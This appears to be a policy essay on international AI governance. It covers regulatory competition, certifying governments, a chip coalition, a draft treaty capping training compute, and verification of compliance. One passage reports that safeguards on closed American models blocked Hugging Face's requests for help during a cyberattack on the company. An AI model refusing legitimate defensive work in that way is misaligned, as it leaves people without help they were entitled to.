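Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe how rival governments regulate the same technology as a game in three steps. A government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies comply, leave the market or move the regulated activity elsewhere, as Google did when it scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable than in Europe. The government then accepts the evasion or extends its law abroad.

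Other governments respond, some by offering companies weaker rules to attract jobs and investment, and some by writing rules that keep foreign products out. Lancieri and colleagues think the result depends mainly on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by making separate versions of a product.

| Outcome | When it arises | An example from the article |
|---|---|---|
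| Multiple local regimes | Companies can adapt to different rules cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Governments find that conflicting rules cost too much | Competition law |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Companies follow one large market's strict rule everywhere | USB-C chargers on iPhones |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

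For AI, they expect regulation to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. Governments care too much about leading in AI to let a foreign regulator set their rules, but separate national systems are expensive, so groups of friendly countries may align some of their rules. The United States and Europe might do so partly to isolate China.

In November, tighter chip controls and a friendly summit came in the same week, which fits this forecast well. Another prediction, that high-quality data would replace computing power as the main bottleneck in AI, has done less well so far. Governments are still fighting mostly over chips. The difference matters for any agreement because inspectors can count chips much more easily than data.

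Lancieri and colleagues accept that broad harmonisation is possible if governments come to agree that AI threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do. Official opinion in China has moved some way towards that view, judging by the country's 2026 safety guidance. Trump, by contrast, blames "negative forces" for warnings about "things that won't happen". This disagreement corresponds to the case in the game above where one government puts the danger at 5 and the other at 2.

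### Certifying governments instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would set minimum standards for AI and certify countries that enforce them. Its auditors would examine China's regulator, for example, and the regulator would examine DeepSeek. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits governments' safety oversight, and the American aviation authority stops airlines from adding flights to the United States if their government's oversight falls short.

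A country without a certificate would lose trade whether it had failed the audit or refused to join. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country, and could also refuse to sell the country advanced chips. If China stayed out, a washing machine that engineers in Guangdong designed with an uncertified AI model could lose its American buyers.

Ordinary market-access conditions are weak because they threaten only the small sums that Chinese developers earn from American customers. A threat to restrict trade in goods would put more pressure on Beijing. The United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024, and losing even a modest part of that trade would hurt Beijing more than losing every American subscription to a Chinese chatbot.

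Enforcing the ban would be difficult, though. A customs officer cannot tell which model a manufacturer used to help design a washing machine, and the manufacturer could claim it was a certified one. Officials could presume that every product from an uncertified country breaks the rule, as the EU presumes high emissions for undocumented steel, but that would be close to an embargo on China. American importers would fight it, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which many American manufacturers need.

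Auditing governments is less intrusive than inspecting companies, so more countries might accept it. But it depends on the government's good faith, because a regulator with excellent rules and well-trained staff can still ignore a laboratory that the government's leaders want to protect. The plan also leaves out military AI, so an army could keep developing systems that civilian companies are not allowed to develop.

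### A coalition that starts without China

Countries that already want stricter rules could begin without waiting for others. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and keep advanced chips from states that would undercut the rules. Members could accept one another's tests and inspect one another's regulators, but they would have to monitor non-members from outside, using chip sales records, satellites and intelligence.

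In a coalition that included the United States, Canada and France, an American company could not escape the rules by training in Canada, and a French company could not take its customers by skipping tests. The coalition would also ease competitive pressure in other countries that joined. Suppose a developer stands to lose $400 million a year in foreign sales because its overseas rivals escape an American rule. If countries that account for three-quarters of those sales adopted the same rule for every seller, the loss would fall to about $100 million.

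Chinese developers would remain free outside the coalition, and China is recruiting countries too. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Withholding chips, the coalition's main sanction, would confirm that fear and could push undecided countries towards Beijing.

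At the same Security Council meeting, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face said that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his company's requests for help during the summer's attack on it, so his team used an open Chinese model instead. Governments that remember this may not see Chinese open-weight models mainly as a hazard. A coalition would be more attractive if members also received defensive tools and affordable access to computing power.

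### A treaty that limits training

The strictest proposals would have the United States and China limit AI development itself. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superhuman AI until people can control it, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. DeepSeek used roughly three times that amount to train its V3 model in 2024, so the agreement would stop nearly all current frontier training. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Members would deny chips to countries that stayed out, and could take protective measures against any state pursuing superhuman AI.

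A limit could take milder forms, and who gained would depend largely on which form it took. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries stop at today's American level, Chinese developers catch up in seven months. If both instead halve their pace, the gap in ability stays the same, and China needs 14 months to reach today's American level. Washington could reasonably reject a ceiling because it favours the country behind, and Beijing could reasonably reject an equal slowdown because it preserves the American lead, even if both governments feared losing control of AI.

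A matching delay before release might be easier to negotiate. If developers in both countries waited three months before selling or using a new model, the seven-month gap would remain and neither country would gain customers from the other's delay.

Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with limits that nobody opposes, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have agreed to a small version of the alert system without the first two steps. Altman also asked for shared incident reports. He told the council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which suggests that companies have some freedom to act before any treaty.

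### Checking that the other side complies

How hard it is to verify a training limit depends on how much computing power a cheater would have to hide. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, at a realistic rate of use. The time a secret site needs to reach a limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
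|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

One smuggling network that the Justice Department broke up in 2025 handled roughly 5,000 chips' worth of hardware. With that many chips, a developer could exceed the draft treaty's limit in under a week but would need 19 months to exceed 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A higher limit is much easier to police, but it permits more dangerous models. Both limits become less protective as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

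Large sites are hard to hide because a data centre with 100,000 of these chips uses well over 100 megawatts, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines. But a thousand chips fit in an ordinary commercial building. Even at a known site, a satellite cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check how a developer trained its model. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model's weights. The developer would keep its training data and code, and declare how it trained the model between records. Inspectors would then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training. If the declaration was true, they would get nearly the same weights. They would also need an inventory of chips, since a developer could do forbidden training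 on undeclared ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues combine this kind of check with others. They describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. A treaty signed in Miami this month would therefore have to rely on human inspectors, intelligence and incomplete chip records.

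Inspection is harder because it could expose trade secrets. A Chinese official who can confirm how OpenAI trained a model might also learn how to copy it, and Chinese developers would have the same fear about American inspectors. Engineers are trying to design equipment that shows an inspector only whether a training run stayed within the limit. Both governments would have to trust that equipment, though each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

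### The case against safety treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, oppose binding limits on American AI, though they think dialogue is wise. They doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means when people within a single country disagree about it. They also expect verification to fail, because the cost of training capable models is falling, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and bulky equipment. Inspectors would also need deep access to models, data and code that companies regard as valuable secrets.

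Their objection about definitions is strong against a treaty that promises fair or democratic AI, but much weaker against one based on counting computing operations or testing whether a model can help someone make nerve gas. Their point about access is also weaker than it was. They cite companies that refused to give early AI safety institutes access to unreleased models, but by September 2026 Anthropic was promising outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Still, giving access to a domestic evaluator is a far smaller concession than giving it to a foreign government.

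McBride and Thierer's main claim is that governments cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous programme to make those weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Under the treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. The United States later accused Russia of violating the treaty and withdrew in 2019. This history suggests that an authoritarian government can keep an agreement that others can check, at least while it still sees some benefit.

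Even a dishonest government has to consider how long it can go undetected. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cheater gains 2 in each round while its rival still holds back. After the rival finds out, both race, and the cheater loses 4 a round compared with keeping the agreement. If the agreement would otherwise last ten more rounds, a cheater comes out ahead only if it stays undetected for at least seven of them, so even imperfect inspections can be enough to deter cheating.

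That calculation fails if a few months of secret work bring a permanent advantage, because the cheater then doesn't care about later rounds. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly have equally good reason to fear losing control of it and to fear a rival's secret project, so they need a treaty most but also have the most reason to distrust one. If leads are usually brief, as Arbel and Tokson argue, a cheater gains less, and a treaty with some gaps may hold.

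McBride and Thierer also warn that other countries would use American limits to catch up. This is a strong argument against limits that bind only the United States, but a weaker one against a verified limit on both countries, since China could catch up only as far as the terms allowed.

### Whether domestic rules have to come first

An American president could not currently keep a promise to Xi to limit AI training. The White House has only voluntary arrangements with developers, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Congress would probably have to pass a separate statute before officials could stop a company's training run. Chinese negotiators know this, so some supporters of regulation argue that the United States needs domestic rules before it can make a credible promise.

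Domestic rules could also show that a country means what it says. In an assurance game, China should hold back only if it believes the United States is likely to do the same. An American law that already imposes real costs on American companies is better evidence of American restraint than a speech. It would also give the United States experienced inspectors and tested methods to offer other countries. American laws on bribery and bank capital both preceded international agreements on those subjects.

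If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the United States gains nothing by restricting its own developers first. China would keep racing, and the United States would have given away a concession it might have traded. That risk is small for disclosure rules and short tests but serious for a cap on training.

Congress could reduce that risk with a conditional law that required testing and reporting at once but limited training only after China had adopted an equivalent limit that inspectors could verify. The American limit would lapse if China abandoned its own. Regulators could prepare before the limit took effect, and American developers would not have to hold back alone. But if Beijing passed a law with the same condition, neither limit would ever take effect, because each would require the other to be in place first. The two governments would still have to agree on a common starting date and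 on who decides whether the conditions have been met.
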